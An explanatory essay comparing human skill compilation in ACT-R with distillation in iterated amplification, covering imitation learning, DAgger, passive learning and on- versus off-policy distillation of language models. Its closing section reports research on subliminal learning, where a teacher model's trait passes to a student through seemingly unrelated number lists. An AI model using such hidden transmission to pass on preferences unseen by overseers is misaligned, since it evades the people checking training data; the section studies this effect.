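# How human skill compilation differs from training a network on amplified outputs

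## What is being compared when distillation is likened to a person becoming skilled?

Skill compilation is the change by which practice turns a slow, step-by-step procedure into a fast one that needs little attention. A learner driver thinks through clutch, gear and accelerator in order, but after a few years can change gear while holding a conversation. Distillation is a machine learning technique in which engineers train a network, called the student, to give directly the answers that a slower or larger system, called the teacher, produced. In both cases, a deliberate process that takes more effort or computation comes first and a quicker one takes over its work, so it is natural to describe distillation as a machine's way of becoming practised.

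The comparison matters most for iterated amplification, a training method that *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed for tasks too large for any person to perform or judge alone. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of a model answer those, and the person combines the answers. This step, called amplification, lets the group answer questions that a single copy cannot. In the next step, distillation, a network learns to give the group's answer at once, and copies of the improved network then help with harder questions. The hope is that the network will be able to do quickly what the group did slowly. People seem to make a similar transfer whenever they practise, so human skill is an encouraging precedent if the two processes are alike in the relevant ways.

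### How people compile a skill

ACT, a theory of the mind by the psychologist John Anderson, explains skill as the movement of knowledge from declarative to procedural memory. Declarative memory holds facts, including instructions and worked examples, and procedural memory holds production rules of the form "if this situation, then do that". A beginner has heard or read the facts of a task but has no rules for it, and so must use general-purpose rules to retrieve each fact, work out what it implies and act on it. Early performance is slow and full of slips because the beginner can retrieve only one fact at a time and sometimes fails to retrieve it. *Skill Acquisition* (Anderson, 1985) points out the advantage that people can store a fact before they know what use it will have, although they then have to turn it into behaviour later.

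Anderson's learning process has two parts, proceduralization and composition. Proceduralization builds a fact into a rule, so applying the rule no longer requires retrieving the fact. Composition merges rules that fire in sequence into a single rule with the same effect. Suppose one rule tests condition C1 and performs action A1, and the next tests C2 and performs A2. The merged rule tests C1 and any part of C2 that A1 would not bring about. It performs both actions, but leaves out any subgoal that the first rule set only for the second to fulfil. The learner's goals determine which rules can merge, because steps that served the same goal belong together.

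A small sum shows both parts at work. It comes from Taatgen and Lee, in *Production Compilation*, a 2003 article on the mechanism that replaced Anderson's original one. Someone who has to add three numbers starts with three general rules:

1. If the goal is to add three numbers, ask memory for the sum of the first two.
2. If that sum has arrived, ask memory for the sum of it and the third number.
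3. If the second sum has arrived, give it as the answer.

To add 1, 2 and 3, the person fetches 1 + 2 = 3 from memory, then 3 + 3 = 6, and answers 6. Rules 1 and 2 fired in succession, so they can merge into a new rule that includes the fact that 1 + 2 = 3. When the goal is to add 1, 2 and a third number, the new rule fetches the sum of 3 and that number, so the person needs one fetch instead of two. After more practice, this rule merges with rule 3. When the goal is to add 1, 2 and 3, the resulting rule gives the answer 6 without fetching anything.

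Each rule in Taatgen and Lee's mechanism may make at most one request to declarative memory. Under Anderson's older version, which lacked this limit, the three rules could have merged into one general rule that added any three numbers in a single step, which people generally cannot do however long they practise. With the limit, two rules can merge only if the fact passed between them is built into the new rule, so the new rule is always narrower than the rules it came from. Taatgen and Lee expect people to learn the sum of 1, 2 and 3 this way but probably not the sum of 9, 3 and 4, because that sum comes up too rarely.

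None of this deletes the original three rules. *The Acquisition of Robust and Flexible Cognitive Skills* (Taatgen, Huss and colleagues, 2008) describes what happens to a new rule in ACT-R, the current form of the theory. Every rule has a utility, a running estimate of its worth. A new rule starts with a utility of zero, so at first it is never chosen over the rule it came from. Each time the person repeats the same steps and recreates the rule, its utility moves closer to the older rule's. Eventually the new rule is sometimes chosen, and from then on how often it fires depends on its own record. The person in the example therefore keeps adding 1, 2 and 3 the slow way for a while, and can still use the slow way to add 9, 3 and 4.

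Other theories of skill also begin with a general method that already works, if slowly, for the person who will later be fast. In Gordon Logan's instance theory, which Taatgen and colleagues also review, every solved problem leaves a memory. On the next occasion, the person uses whichever answer comes first, whether from one of those memories or from the general procedure. Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom proposed chunking, in which a person who solves part of a problem gains a rule that solves that part in one step. The theories differ in the size of the piece that becomes automatic, which is a whole problem for Logan, a subtask for Newell and Rosenbloom, and a pair of adjacent steps in ACT-R.

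Moreover, ACT-R compiles a record of the learner's own activity. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, describes how the architecture keeps the last rule that fired, with the particular values it fired on, and merges it with the next rule to fire. He says that selecting and applying a rule takes about 50 milliseconds in models of human behaviour. Replacing three rules with one therefore saves about a tenth of a second in the sum above, and skipping the two memory retrievals saves more.

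Anderson's evidence that people do this came largely from students of the programming language LISP. One of them had to define a function called FIRST, which returns the first item of a list. She had a template and an example that converted Fahrenheit to centigrade, and she copied their structure piece by piece, with several false starts. Anderson's simulation of her solution condensed it into two new rules, one for the layout of a definition and one for naming its argument. Students who used a computer tutor went on from FIRST to a harder function, SECOND. Their median errors in the layout fell from two to none, and the median time to type it fell from 237 seconds to 96. For the argument, median errors fell from three to none and median time from 96 seconds to 26. Such steep drops after one problem fit the theory, but a student who simply remembered the first program would also have been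 quicker with the second.

An experiment that Anderson ran with Jean McKendree addresses that objection better. Students evaluated pairs of LISP functions, some pairs twelve times a day and others four times. The individual functions came up equally often, and the lists were new each time, so nobody could recall an old answer. Over four days the students took an average of 6.55 seconds for the frequent pairs and 8.61 for the less frequent ones. They had become faster at the specific combinations they practiced more, as composition predicts.

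Taatgen and Lee then modeled a more complex task, a simulated air traffic control game in which players bring planes from a queue through holding positions to a runway. They gave a computer model the instructions as facts, along with general rules for looking, remembering and pressing keys, and relied on production compilation for the rest. The number of planes it landed over ten ten-minute trials closely tracked the figures for 65 undergraduates (r² = 0.97). The model initially did better than the students because it had all the instructions and the screen layout in memory from the start. A fitted learning curve is weaker support than the LISP pairs, since Logan's theory and chunking also predict that people speed up.

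Anderson had given up the theory's original mechanism by 1998, partly for lack of evidence and partly because it could learn bad rules too easily, some of which sent the simulated mind into an endless loop or made it stop early. Taatgen and Lee's version is more constrained, but it can still compile a mistake, so people too can become faster without becoming more correct. A player who once landed a DC-10 on the short runway may reuse that memory until it becomes a rule that DC-10s go on the short runway, which in the game is true only in some weather.

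### How iterated amplification works

Christiano and colleagues call the human expert H and the model X. To answer a question, H poses a subquestion and a copy of X answers it. H reads the reply, poses another subquestion, and after a fixed number of rounds gives a final answer. H and the copies of X together are the teacher. X alone is the student, which is trained to predict the teacher's final answer from the question.

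Because H's time is scarce, a second network, H′, learns to imitate H from transcripts of which subquestions H asked and what H concluded from the replies. Splitting a problem and combining the pieces is easier than solving it, so H′ can learn from comparatively few transcripts. But it has to keep learning throughout the run, because X's replies change as X improves and H′ must predict how H would react to them. Most of the training data comes from H′ and X working together, with H taking part only occasionally.

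At the start, X answers at random, so it can't help H. H can still answer the simplest questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then answer slightly harder questions by breaking them into simple ones that X can handle, X learns those answers too, and the process repeats. Written out in full, the work behind a late answer would be a tree of questions, subquestions and answers, with a separate copy handling each question. Training never runs the whole tree. Each round splits a question only once, and X answers the subquestions directly, using what it learned in earlier rounds.

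The clearest of the five test problems is permutation powering. A permutation σ rearranges a set of elements, sending each one to a place of its own. Applying it k times to an element x gives σᵏ(x), and the task is to say where x ends up, for values of k from 2 to 63. The split uses two identities:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

An even power of a permutation σ can be computed by applying half that power twice, and an odd power needs one more application of σ. Suppose σ acts on eight elements, sending 1 to 3, 3 to 6, 6 to 2, 2 to 5, 5 to 8 and 8 back to 1, while swapping 4 and 7. To compute σ⁵(1), H′ sends the question σ²(1) to a copy of X and gets back 6. It then sends σ²(6) to another copy and gets back 5. Finally, it looks up σ(5), which is 8. Christiano and colleagues call single applications of σ primitive questions, and their correct answers always come directly from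 the problem. The training example for X contains only the question σ⁵(1) and the answer 8, without the intermediate results 6 and 5.

Once X can compute fifth powers, a tenth power can be found by applying the fifth power twice. Since σ⁵(1) is 8 and σ⁵(8) is 5, σ¹⁰(1) is 5. Squares and cubes can be computed without X. Powers 4 to 7 are built from squares and cubes, powers 8 to 15 are built from powers 4 to 7, and so on up to the top level, which covers powers 32 to 63. The fully expanded tree for a 63rd power ends in 63 lookups, but a training step at that level needs only two answers from X and one lookup.

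Errors can build up from one level to the next. X was always somewhat less accurate than its teacher, and the teacher at one level was slightly less accurate than X at the level below, because it needed several of X's answers to be right at once. If X were right 95% of the time and its mistakes were independent, the teacher would get a question with two subquestions right about 90% of the time. To limit this, Christiano and colleagues started each problem at size 8 and raised the size, up to 64, only when X predicted at least 85% of the teacher's answers correctly. They also used a running average of recent versions of X to answer the subquestions, because early trials suggested that this made training steadier.

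The other four problems have the same character: an unfamiliar structure, a question about it, and a rule for splitting the question.

| Problem | Question | How the question splits | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does x land after k applications of σ? | Apply half the power twice | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | What is the value of a variable in a chain of 64 assignments? | Evaluate the two variables that define it, then look up the result | 6,000 |
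| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of connected points that contains x? | Find a point on the way to a labelled one, then ask for its label | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links? | Find the first point on the way, ask for the distance from there, add one | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do the values of a function add up to over all inputs that match a pattern? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |

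For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained the same kind of network by supervised learning, with the correct answer supplied for every question. Amplification solved all five problems and was at worst modestly slower, although nobody gave X a correct answer to a hard question. The supervised network needed tens of millions of labelled examples, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H.

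The saving is in the expert's time. X took slightly more training steps than the supervised network did, so it must have trained on about as many examples, but H′ and the copies of X generated them. Generating one training pair takes between three and ten calls to X and to H′, and X then trains on the pair about ten times. Generating the data therefore takes roughly as much computation as learning from it, which about doubles the computation per question.

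H was also a program rather than a person. Christiano and colleagues wrote a short one for each problem that split questions perfectly, and they acknowledged that the experiment therefore does not show whether people can split interesting real questions, or whether a network could learn the messy ways in which people would do it. They chose the range of training questions so that every subquestion would also appear as a question, which a designer could not count on elsewhere. Each problem also had a correct answer against which to check X at the end, which the method's intended uses would lack. The experiment did show that a student can learn from a teacher built partly out of copies of itself, keep improving, and reach answers that the hand-written H could not have produced in one step.

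For harder cases, Christiano and colleagues rely on an argument. They imagine a person comparing two designs for a city's public transport, using copies of X to estimate costs, find the riders each plan serves badly and look for risks. They argue that the division of labour need not be efficient. If ten copies together do 10% better than one, X can still learn from the difference. They assume that a person can always coordinate several copies of X into something better than a single copy.

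A compiled production rule condenses particular steps that the person took, and a psychologist who knows the theory can list them. X is not condensed from the teacher's steps in this way. The problem is split into parts only to generate training data, the split is then discarded, and X may reach its answers by an entirely different method. Christiano and colleagues count this as a strength, because solving a problem in separate pieces can be much less efficient than solving it whole. But it also means that the student may not use a sensible procedure even if the teacher does.

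### The comparison drawn in 2017

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) explicitly compares its method to human learning. The method, expert iteration, trains a program to play Hex, a board game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of the board. The program combines a slow tree search, which plays out thousands of possible continuations before picking a move, with a fast network that proposes moves immediately. The paper likens the network to System 1, the quick, automatic kind of human thinking in psychology's dual-process theory, and the search to System 2, the slow, rule-following kind.

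The program alternates between two steps. In the first, the network learns to imitate the moves that the search chose, which the paper compares to "a human improving their intuition for the task by studying example problems". In the second, the search uses the improved network to choose which continuations to explore, as a player with better instincts wastes less time on hopeless lines. This improves the search, which then gives the network better moves to imitate. The finished program beat MoHex 1.0, a former champion program.

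Christiano and colleagues describe iterated amplification as very similar to expert iteration, except that the person and the copies of X replace the search, and there is no game result to determine what counts as good. The comparison with a person becoming skilled therefore carries over, but it is looser than it first appears, because studying example problems is a different activity from practising a procedure. A chess student who reads through a grandmaster's games sees good moves and has to work out or guess why they were good. The LISP students in Anderson's work wrote the programs themselves, and on his account their new rules were condensed from what they had done. The 2017 comparison is sound in describing how fast judgement guides slow analysis and slow analysis trains fast judgement. It leaves open whether a network that imitates search results goes through anything like compilation.

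### How a student copies its teacher

A network assigns a probability to every answer it could produce, and training adjusts its weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce a penalty called the loss. In the simplest form of distillation, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the student assigned to the teacher's answer. The loss is about 0.22 if that probability was 0.8, and about 2.3 if it was 0.1. It depends only on that probability, not on whether the teacher's answer was right or how the teacher produced it.

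Anthony and colleagues tried this form and a richer one. For a position s where the search settled on the move a*, the simple loss is

−log π(a*|s)

where π(a|s) is the probability that the network gives to a move a. The richer version uses the fact that the search divides its effort among many moves. If n(s,a) counts how many of its n(s) simulated games began with the move a, the loss becomes

−Σₐ [n(s,a)/n(s)] log π(a|s)

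with the sum running over all possible moves. Say the search spent 6,000 of its 10,000 simulations on one move and 4,000 on another. The simple loss pushes the network to put everything on the first. The richer one is lowest when the network splits its probability 60 to 40, so the network also learns that the choice was close. Christiano and colleagues trained X in the simple way, on the teacher's final answers.

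It also matters whether the student learns from situations the teacher reached or from ones it reached itself. In off-policy training, the student learns from text or actions that the teacher produced. In on-policy training, the student makes its own attempts and the teacher scores or corrects them. A student trained only off-policy has seen only the situations a competent teacher gets into. Once it makes a mistake of its own, it may face a situation its training never covered, and one mistake can lead to the next. Anthony and colleagues addressed this by letting the network play, collecting the positions it reached, and running the search on each one to find what move it would choose. Those positions are closer to the ones the network meets when it plays by itself.

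Iterated amplification in its 2018 form is mostly off-policy. The designers chose the range of questions, the teacher answered them, and nobody graded X's own attempts. This did little harm in these problems, where an answer to a permutation question is only two symbols long and X has hardly any room to go off course. X would have much more room in an essay or a computer program. X's own ability still affects its training, because copies of X supply the subanswers, so a weakness in X shows up in the answers it learns from. A person who practises is on-policy almost by definition, because the attempts, good and bad, are their own.

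### Seven differences

Human compilation and distillation part ways on at least seven points, and a difference may help the network as easily as hurt it.

- The rules that merge in ACT-R are rules the learner has just used. X learns from answers that H′ put together out of other copies' work.
- A person compiling a sum has the intermediate results in mind. X receives the question and the final answer, although in the 2018 problems it could also read the whole structure in question, which H and H′ never saw in full.
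- Compression has limits on both sides. People need a separate rule for each familiar sum, while a network has a fixed number of layers in which to produce each symbol of its answer, and a long chain of steps may not fit.
- LISP students improved sharply after one problem. Networks on the 2018 problems needed examples by the tens of millions.
- A new production rule joins the old ones and has to earn its place among them. Training a network on something new changes the same weights that store everything else it can do.
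- When the LISP student put a bracket in the wrong place, the computer rejected her program. Apart from the lookups at the bottom of the tree, X's training answers come from its own side, and a mistake that H′ and X share meets no such resistance.
- People go on compiling for as long as they use a skill. A distilled network stops changing when its training stops, and while it only imitates, its teacher's performance is the mark it aims for.

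## Does it matter that the student did not do the work it learns from?

People compile steps they have just taken themselves, while X trains on answers that H′ assembled from the replies of copies of X. Can a learner learn as well from data that something else produced as from data it produced itself? And do the copies count as something else, given that they are recent versions of X?

Producing training data means getting into the situations the learner will train on and supplying a good response to each. A person practising alone does both, while in off-policy training the teacher does both. Much of the evidence concerns on-policy training, in which the student gets into the situations and the teacher supplies the responses.

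### How a copier's mistakes compound

A program can learn to drive by copying an expert. Say that, in the situations the expert gets into, the program picks a different action from the expert's with probability e. A drive has T steps, and each step gets a penalty between 0 and 1. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains that the program's total penalty can exceed the expert's by as much as eT². The limit grows with the square of T because one early mistake can put the program in situations the expert never got into, where it can make many more mistakes.

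*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short version of the argument. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is e(1 − e)ᵗ⁻¹. If the copier never recovers, it loses all T − t + 1 steps from step t onward. With e = 0.001 and T = 100, the copier makes at least one mistake in about 9.5% of drives, and on those drives it loses about half the steps. Its average loss over all drives is about 4.9 steps, which is within the limit of eT² = 10.

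Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost is at most ueT if e is instead the copier's error rate in the situations that its own actions lead to. Here u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If u is 1, the limit in the example falls from 10 to 0.1.

Their method for reaching a low error rate in those situations is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. First the expert performs the task and the learner trains on a record of it. Then the learner performs the task, and the expert says what it would have done at each point. The learner trains on these responses together with all the earlier data, and the cycle repeats. Ross and colleagues used DAgger to train programs to steer in a kart-racing game and to play Super Mario Bros., and it outperformed earlier methods on both. The expert supplies every response the learner trains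 on, while the learner contributes only situations, including those its own mistakes lead to.

How much this helps depends on u. A driver who drifts towards the verge can steer back within a few steps, so u is small. But if one wrong action can ruin the whole drive, u can be as large as T, and the limit is eT² again. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that in the worst case a learner gains nothing from questioning the expert.

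The case against plain copying is also weaker than the eT² limit suggests, because that limit treats the error rate as fixed. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, instead analyze how many demonstrations a copier needs. They assume that it trains with the same logarithmic loss as X and could in principle reproduce the expert exactly. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and the copier uses one set of weights for every step, the number of demonstrations it needs grows in proportion to T rather than T². Without further assumptions, methods that consult the expert during training cannot improve on this.

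Foster and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. With total reward scaled to the same range, the copier fell no further behind the expert on long runs than on short ones. But some of their assumptions do not suit language models. A small student may be unable to reproduce a large teacher, and a teacher that samples its words does not always do the same thing in the same situation. With such a teacher, the growth with T² can return. Foster and colleagues also expect interaction to help in practice for reasons that current theory is too coarse to capture.

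For distillation of single answers, T is the number of steps in which the student's earlier output affects its later input. A student that answers with one symbol has T = 1, so eT² and eT are equal. X answers the permutation questions with two symbols, so the limits differ by at most a factor of two. Compounding starts to matter when the student writes something long or works through a task as an agent.

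A system that uses X repeatedly can also go off course even if every answer is short. Suppose one copy gives H′ a strange reply, and H′ then asks the next copy a question unlike anything X trained on. That copy is now in the same position as the lost driver. Christiano and colleagues avoided this by making sure every subquestion also came up in training.

### An active and a passive learner with the same data

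A psychology experiment suggests that seeing the right situations may not be enough for a learner, even though it should prevent compounding error, which is a problem of coverage. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein linked pairs of kittens so that one walked about and its movements carried the other along. Both saw much the same things, but only the kitten that walked learned to guide its movements properly by sight.

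In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) set up the same arrangement with two game-playing programs. Both were Double-DQN agents, which estimate the future score each available action would bring and usually take the action with the highest estimate. The active agent played Atari games and learned from the results. The passive agent had the same architecture but different random starting weights, and it trained on the same batches of the active agent's experience in the same order. It played only when the experimenters tested it.

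The passive agent generally failed to learn from data that was sufficient for its partner. This held across 57 Atari games and several other kinds of task and agent. After 100 million steps, the two agents rated different actions as best in more than three quarters of situations on average. In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive agent also badly overestimated the value of some actions, and the overestimates grew as training went on.

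Ostrovski and colleagues trace the failure to actions that rarely appear in the data. Suppose an agent overrates jumping at a certain point in a game. An active agent jumps, loses a life and lowers its estimate. A passive agent that makes the same error may never correct it, because the active agent it learns from has no reason to jump there. When the passive agent finally plays, it jumps and loses a life. In line with this, the passive agent did relatively better when the active agent made more random moves. More training on the same data made the passive agent worse.

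A second version removed the difference in starting weights. The experimenters trained one agent for a while, then split it into two identical copies. One copy stopped learning but kept playing, and the other trained on the record of that play. At the split, the learner was therefore training on what it would have done itself. Its performance still collapsed in all but the easiest games. So an agent may be unable even to keep a skill it already has if it trains only on a fixed policy's experience.

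The gap between the agents shrank substantially when 10 to 20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own games, and it disappeared when half did. Training the passive network to reproduce the active network's outputs, instead of training it on the rewards in the games, helped almost as much. This closed the gap completely in some games, but some of it remained in others.

That last result is the closest to distillation, and it suggests that passive learning is less dangerous for language models than the rest of the experiment implies. The Atari agents had to work out from rewards how good each action was, including actions they had hardly seen, and then chose whichever looked best, so one large overestimate was enough to spoil their play. A student that copies text has an easier task. Its probabilities for the next token must add up to one, so training it to favour the teacher's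 token pushes the others down. A copying student can still go wrong in situations the teacher never encountered, which may be why copying did not close the gap in every game. But passivity seems to be much less harmful when the learner receives good answers than when it receives someone else's rewards.

### A Hex player that never ran the search

A learner can perform well without doing the work behind the answers it learns from. In the Hex program of Anthony and colleagues, the network ran no search during play, yet it clearly matched the 10,000-simulation search it had learned from. It won 87 of their 162 games, or 54%, which is too close to even over that many games to show that it was the stronger player.

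Anthony and colleagues first trained the network on 100,000 positions from games that a weaker search had played, each labelled with the move the full search chose. They then added three batches of 100,000 positions from the network's own games, as in DAgger. This raised its playing strength by 120 Elo points, enough to win about two games in three against its earlier self. They did not test adding 300,000 more positions from the weaker search's games instead, so some of the improvement may have come from having four times as much data rather than from the source of the positions.

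The network also didn't need to match the search's choice in every position. After the first 100,000 training positions, its top move differed from the search's in nearly half of test positions. Many Hex positions have several moves of similar strength. The richer loss, which accounts for close choices, made the network about 50 Elo points stronger than the simple loss did, although both versions predicted the search's choice about equally well.

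The Hex evidence therefore favours distillation on the question of who did the work. The network needed at least some training on positions from its own play, but it never had to find the good moves itself. A human player who skipped all the analysis and still played as well as someone who had done it would be remarkable.

### People who watch and people who practise

People learn some skills by watching. In 2005 Andrew Mattar and Paul Gribble showed volunteers a video of someone learning to reach for targets while a robot arm pushed the person's hand off course. When the volunteers later tried the task themselves, they did better than others who had watched similar movements by someone who wasn't learning. Volunteers who had watched someone learn to resist a different push did worse. The volunteers seem to have learned from seeing how the person corrected errors, because a video of well-practised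 reaching would not show what the push does or how to counter it.

But watching only partly substitutes for practice. In experiments published by Charles Shea and colleagues in 2000, people who had practised a movement task later did better on it than people who had only watched. On a changed version of the task, the two groups did about equally well, and people who had alternated between watching and practising did better than those who had only practised. The result for alternating resembles what happened in Hex, where the network learned from both the search's positions and its own.

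The human results are an imperfect guide to distillation because everyone in these studies already had years of experience moving their arms. They could relate what they saw to actions they already knew how to perform. A student network that starts from a trained language model has a similar advantage, but one that starts from random weights, like X in 2018, does not.

### Whose text should a language model learn from?

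By 2025 many developers favoured on-policy distillation for language models, in which the teacher scores each token of the student's answer by how likely the teacher would have been to write that token at that point. Supporters say the method improves results on unfamiliar problems and reduces forgetting. But comparisons with ordinary copying often changed several things at once, including the loss function.

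Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, varied these separately. They trained students with one billion parameters to match teachers with eight billion on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems. Either the student or the teacher wrote the text, and the loss took one of two forms. If π_T(v) and π_S(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to a token v, the two losses at each point in the text are

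forward: Σᵥ π_T(v) log [π_T(v)/π_S(v)]

reverse: Σᵥ π_S(v) log [π_S(v)/π_T(v)]

The forward loss is high when the student gives low probability to outputs that the teacher gives high probability, and the reverse loss is high when the student gives high probability to outputs that the teacher gives low probability. Developers usually use the forward loss on text the teacher generated and the reverse loss on text the student generated, but either loss can be used on either text.

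The best students scored about the same whether they trained on their own text (72% on average) or the teacher's (73%). With the forward loss, scores stayed between 71% and 73% whatever the source of the text or the learning rate. With the reverse loss, they ranged from 35% to 72%, and the student usually needed to train on its own text to do well. Some of the reputation of on-policy training may therefore come from studies that used a loss that works badly without it.

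The student's own text did help with harder problems. Piskorz and colleagues trained students on three-number puzzles from Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and then tested them on four-number puzzles. Students that had learned from their own text scored 10 to 15% higher than those that had learned from the teacher's. This lead did not reliably last when the students later trained by reinforcement learning on four-number puzzles, and some students that had learned from the teacher's text finished highest.

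Most of these answers were also short, with teachers averaging between 94 and 135 tokens, so mistakes had few chances to compound. On a set of mathematics problems where the teacher's answers averaged 622 tokens, a student trained on its own text with the reverse loss did best. We would expect this if errors compound, but Piskorz and colleagues ran each condition only once and call the advantage suggestive.

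In *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) tried an in-between method, in which the student wrote one answer to every problem before training began, then trained on that fixed set with the teacher's scores. This beat ordinary on-policy distillation in 14 of 17 teacher-student pairs, with models of up to 235 billion parameters. In one pair, the student's average score on four sets of competition mathematics rose from 18.3% to 57.4% with its old answers and to 44.9% with fresh ones, while the teacher scored 62.1%. When they limited training answers to a quarter of the original length, the final gap between old and fresh answers for that pair was about four points. They also tried training on text written by the teacher in two pairs, and the student's old answers gave better results in both.

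DAgger's guarantee assumes an expert whose advice is good wherever the learner ends up, and Zhao and colleagues think that language models break this assumption. As a student trains, its answers often become longer and fall into loops of self-correction. The teacher would never write such text, so its scores on it become a poor guide. The students that gained most from old answers were generally those whose likely tokens overlapped least with the teacher's at the start. When the two were already similar, fresh answers were sometimes slightly better. Training on old answers also requires a student that can already write a sensible answer, and fresh answers worked better with an untuned student.

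So language models sometimes benefit from training on their own attempts, but far less consistently than the driving example suggests. This is mostly good for iterated amplification, because a teacher made of many copies takes a lot of compute to run, and running it once on a fixed set of questions takes less than running it again to correct every new attempt.

### Are earlier copies the student's former self?

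A network can learn from attempts by its earlier versions. Such attempts were still useful to Zhao and colleagues' student networks at the end of training, even though the networks had changed a good deal by then. The copies that answer X's subquestions are also versions of X from slightly earlier in the same run, so one could say that X did the work itself.

It is partly fair to say that X did the work it learns from, since the copies that answered the subquestions differ from X only by some recent training. But in human practice, it matters that doing the work changes the person who does it. On Taatgen and Lee's account, a person who adds 1, 2 and 3 comes away with the beginnings of a new rule. Answering a subquestion leaves a copy's weights unchanged, and only its answer is kept. X then trains on the final output, without seeing how the copy's answer contributed to it. H′, which chose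 the subquestions and combined the replies, is a different network altogether.

A network can come closer to human practice by learning from its own attempts. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) have a model attempt a problem, then show it the attempt together with feedback, such as an error message from a failed program. With the feedback in view, the model gives different probabilities to the tokens it wrote, and training moves the model without feedback towards those probabilities. The teacher is therefore the same model with access to the feedback. On a set of competitive programming problems, this raised an eight-billion-parameter model to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for a strong reinforcement learning method that learned only from success or failure. It also reached the other method's final score with a quarter as many attempts.

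Hübotter and colleagues found that training was steadier when the teacher lagged behind the student, either as a running average of the student's recent versions or as a blend of the current student with the original. Christiano and colleagues had used a running average of their student, X, in the same way. A lagging teacher may therefore work better than the current student because it changes more slowly.

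A learner's earlier state can also hold it back. In *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, Di, Li and colleagues (2026) study students that learn from several teachers, which can include the student's own starting state. They prove that training with the forward loss gives the student the average of its teachers' probabilities, while training with the reverse loss gives it their geometric mean, found by multiplying the probabilities together, taking a root and rescaling the results to add up to one.

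Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the teacher gives the right one a probability of 0.99. If the student starts with no preference, at 0.5, then with equal weights the average is about 0.75 and the geometric mean, which the reverse loss gives, is about 0.91. The reverse loss therefore keeps more of the teacher's preference for the right answer. But if the student starts with a strong bad habit and gives the right answer only 0.001, the average is about 0.50 and the geometric mean falls to about 0.24. On-policy distillation usually uses the reverse loss, so it should work well when the student starts with no preference and badly when it starts with a strong preference for the wrong answer. This result comes from a model of distillation rather than an experiment, but it resembles the difficulty golfers have in unlearning a bad swing.

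### What passes between copies

If it matters that teacher and student are versions of the same network, the same data should affect the student more when it comes from a related model. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported such a result in 2025. They told a language model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then removed everything but the numbers and trained another copy of the original model on the lists, and that copy became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. They called the effect subliminal learning. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) recall in *Beyond Owls* that the preference passed between models with the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

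The usual explanation begins with the shared starting weights, θ₀. Suppose that acquiring the preference moved the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ, so that they are now θ₀ + Δ, while the student is still at θ₀. For any input, let J be the matrix that gives the change in the network's outputs for a small change in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one training step to reduce the squared difference, with step size η, its weights move by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own is

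Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|² ≥ 0

The overlap can't be negative, whatever the input. A student that imitates the teacher on lists of numbers therefore tends to move in the direction that gave the teacher its love of owls. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) works through a similar one-step case and points out that the argument depends on J being the same for both networks. Networks with different starting weights have different matrices, so the argument does not apply to them.

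Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) show in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that subliminal learning does not require shared starting weights, although they help a great deal. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) concludes that they are required. Tang and colleagues used Pythia, a family of small open language models, some of which differ only in their starting weights or in the order of their training data. They counted how often the student gave the favoured animal a higher probability than any student in a control group did.

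| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

These students saw only the numbers the teacher wrote, much as X sees only final answers. When students wrote their own text and learned from the teacher's full probabilities for every token, preferences also passed between unrelated models. Models with the same starting point had no consistent advantage in that setting. A shared starting point seems to matter most when the student gets little other information from the teacher.

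In one set of tests, Tang and colleagues also paired teachers and students taken from several points between step 2,000 and step 143,000 of their original training. Teachers from step 2,000 passed on a preference for bears to students from much later. Teachers from later stages passed on almost nothing to students from step 2,000, although their own preference was stronger. In iterated amplification, a model's earlier versions teach its later ones, which is the direction that worked in these tests. But the tests used stages of a small model's first training, and rounds of amplification may behave differently.

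Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by leaving a model's weights fixed and training a small adjustment to them. They found that preferences passed only when the adjustment was a suitable size, and not when they trained every weight. The effect also depended on whether the test resembled the training. A student that had learned from a teacher with a preference for wolves mentioned them in 50% of answers when the test began with the same standard instructions as the training, but in only 13% without those instructions. However, Tang and colleagues saw preferences pass when they trained every weight of a small Pythia model, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation. The effect is real but uneven, so it can't safely be assumed or ruled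 out.

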